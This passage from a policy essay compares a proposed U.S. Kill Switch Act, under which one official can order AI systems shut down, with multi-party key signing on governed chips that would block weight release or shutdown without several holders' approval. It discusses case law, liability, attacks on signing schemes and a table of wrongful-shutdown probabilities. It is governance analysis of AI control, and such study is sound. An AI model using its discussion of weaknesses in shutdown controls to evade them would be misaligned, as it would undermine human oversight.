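A statute also has a democratic mandate. Elected legislators would define the power, the Senate confirms the Secretary, and Congress could later narrow or repeal the law. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down, but this does not show that voters would trust a particular official to use that ability.

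Responsibility is easier to trace too, since only one person can give the order. But that responsibility is mostly political. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, though the bill sets no date for the report. The bill offers no compensation to a company that wins in court, or to customers who lost a service by mistake.

Judicial review is a check on a shutdown order, but it comes late. The order would do most of its damage in the first few days, when only the Secretary is reconsidering it. Courts can take months to rule and may let an order stand in the meantime, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

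### What shared signing adds

Requiring signatures can prevent an act, whereas a shutdown order can only come after it. Under the Act, a company may train and release a model without asking anyone, and the government can intervene after an incident. Intervening then is often enough for a hosted service, which the company can switch off, but it doesn't help once the weights are published. A governed chip that keeps the weights encrypted until four holders sign would prevent the company from releasing them without the holders' approval. California's proposal for independent testing during training has the same aim, but it would depend on the company obeying the law.

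Shared signing also protects against a bad official. The Act has the equivalent of a one-of-one threshold, since it gives only one government official, the Secretary, the power to order a shutdown. A Secretary with a political motive can order a wrongful shutdown, and one who is friendly with the industry can ignore a real emergency. If loosening the rules required four of five signatures, a company that had won over one government would still need signatures from elsewhere.

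The third advantage of shared signing is credibility abroad. When the Commerce Department halted foreign use of Mythos and Fable, the affected customers' governments had no vote. The Kill Switch Act would make such decisions more orderly without giving other countries a say in them. A foreign government would have more reason to let its hospitals rely on American models if it held one of the keys.

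The British argument against a kill switch is also a fairly good argument for shared keys. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said an emergency switch would do little to protect people in Britain from "the super intelligences created in the US". British law can cut off access in Britain, but with shared keys a British signature could also count towards stopping a training run in Texas. American companies and the American government would first have to accept chips that gave Britain this power, and they have no obvious reason to do so unless they get something in return.

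### Objections to shared keys

Critics can object that shared keys give public power to unelected people. A council that decides which models may exist is making public policy, even if it is officially a technical body. Supporters can reply that democracies already give such power to judges and central bankers, and that a legislature could choose the key holders, define their grounds for acting and set rules for removing them.

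That reply is harder to rely on under American constitutional law when companies hold keys. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a public commission had the final say. A statute that let three AI companies set binding rules for their rivals would resemble the law struck down in *Carter*. A statute under which private holders advised or checked a public official would be more likely to be upheld. Neither case involved foreign holders, whom no American legislature could summon or dismiss.

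Another worry is that responsibility will disappear. When five organisations share a decision, each can say that the others would have gone ahead anyway. Named signatures and written reasons make this harder, but victims of an accident may also want compensation. If four holders approve an update that does $400 million of damage, a law could make each pay $100 million, or let victims recover the full amount from any of them. The second rule gives every signer a strong reason to check the update, but it would also bankrupt an oversight organisation with a budget of $20 million. A holder that can be sued for approving but never for refusing will also tend to refuse. Insurance funded by the industry levy would help, provided it did not cover dishonesty or signing without a review.

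The signing system would also attract attackers. Stealing one holder's key achieves little under a four-of-five rule, but an attacker might look for a flaw in the chips' signature check, and a single flaw could affect the whole fleet. The Kill Switch Act creates targets too, because every covered company would have to maintain a shutdown system that hackers could try to trigger. Those systems would be separate, so one break-in would usually stop only one company's models. Anyone forging an order from the Secretary would also have to convince the company's staff, who could phone the department to check, which a chip cannot do.

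Chip makers also object on commercial and technical grounds. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that built-in kill switches would be permanent flaws that help hackers and hostile states and damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips abroad, but the security argument could still be right.

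Shared control answers only part of Reber's objection. He particularly criticised single-point controls and secret access, and a published scheme with keys in several countries has neither. Nvidia has also contributed to Caliptra, which refuses to run unsigned firmware, so chip makers do not object to every outside signature. But Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a phone because the phone's owner controls them. A governance key exists to override the owner, even if five organisations share it. Having more key holders also doesn't remove the risk of bugs in the added hardware.

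### Combining legal orders with signatures

A legislature can use both an official and a group of key holders. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to have a way of stopping their systems but leaves the technical details to later rules, in which officials could require signatures.

One way to combine the two approaches is to require a court order before the key holders sign. The government would present its evidence to a judge, as in Anthropic's draft, and the court would issue an order naming the chips, the action and an end date. Each holder would then check that the order is genuine and still in force, and that the requested signature does exactly what the judge authorised. The holders would not rehear the case. Their checks would be meant to stop an official from using a narrow order to install a broad ruleset, and to ensure that several organisations know about every order before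 it takes effect. This works best within one country, since a holder abroad may have no duty to obey the court and might be punished at home for doing so.

Another approach is to let an official order a shutdown but have the chips ignore it without an outside signature. Suppose there is a 5 per cent yearly chance that the official tries to misuse the power, and the same chance that any given holder would go along with it. Suppose also that each holder is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, and that the company receiving the order cannot sign, which leaves four holders:

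| Outside signatures needed | Yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance that a proper order lacks signatures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% |
| One, from a named holder | 0.25% | 5% |
| One, from any of four | 0.93% | 0.0006% |
| Two, from any of four | 0.07% | 0.05% |

Requiring a signature from any one of the four holders would prevent about four-fifths of wrongful shutdowns and almost never delay a proper one. Requiring a second signature would protect much better against abuse but take longer. These figures assume the holders act independently of one another and of the official. If the official's government can pressure all four, the outside signature gives very little protection, so at least one signature should come from abroad.

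The table also leaves out honest disagreement. An official may have classified evidence that no holder can see, and the holders may reasonably refuse to sign without seeing it. For that case, the law could let the official halt a system for 72 hours without any signatures from the holders, and require two signatures to extend the halt. The official could act quickly, and a company would face at most three days of unreviewed shutdown instead of waiting for a court.

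In any of these arrangements, the official's special power needs the same limits as the holders' emergency halt. The official should be able to order only a halt, and should not be able to keep renewing the order on the same evidence.

### Choosing between them

A single official is the better choice when a known company runs the system on its own servers, the danger is growing by the hour, and a mistaken stop would do limited, repairable harm. A hosted model that starts attacking other companies' computers fits this description well, and waiting for foreign signatures would increase the damage. Relying on a single official also requires courts that the government obeys and a legislature willing to question the official.

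Shared signing is better when the decision is hard to reverse, the holders have weeks to consider it and people in several countries would bear the consequences. Releasing the weights of a powerful model is the clearest example. The case for shared signing is also stronger when the government is more likely to misuse the power, for instance by exempting its own military projects from a limit it imposes on everyone else. Shared signing requires governed chips and independent holders with enough staff to review requests. If the only available holders are three companies in one country, a publicly accountable official would be safer.

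An official's order with an outside signature suits cases in between, such as a shutdown that would last for weeks or affect hospitals abroad. The choice also depends on when chips with the necessary controls become available. That is probably years away, and until they are common, most shutdowns will depend on an official, a court or the company itself. A law passed before then could let the official act alone at first and require outside signatures once enough chips can check them. It should set the date or the number of chips in advance, because an official used to acting alone may never agree to the change.
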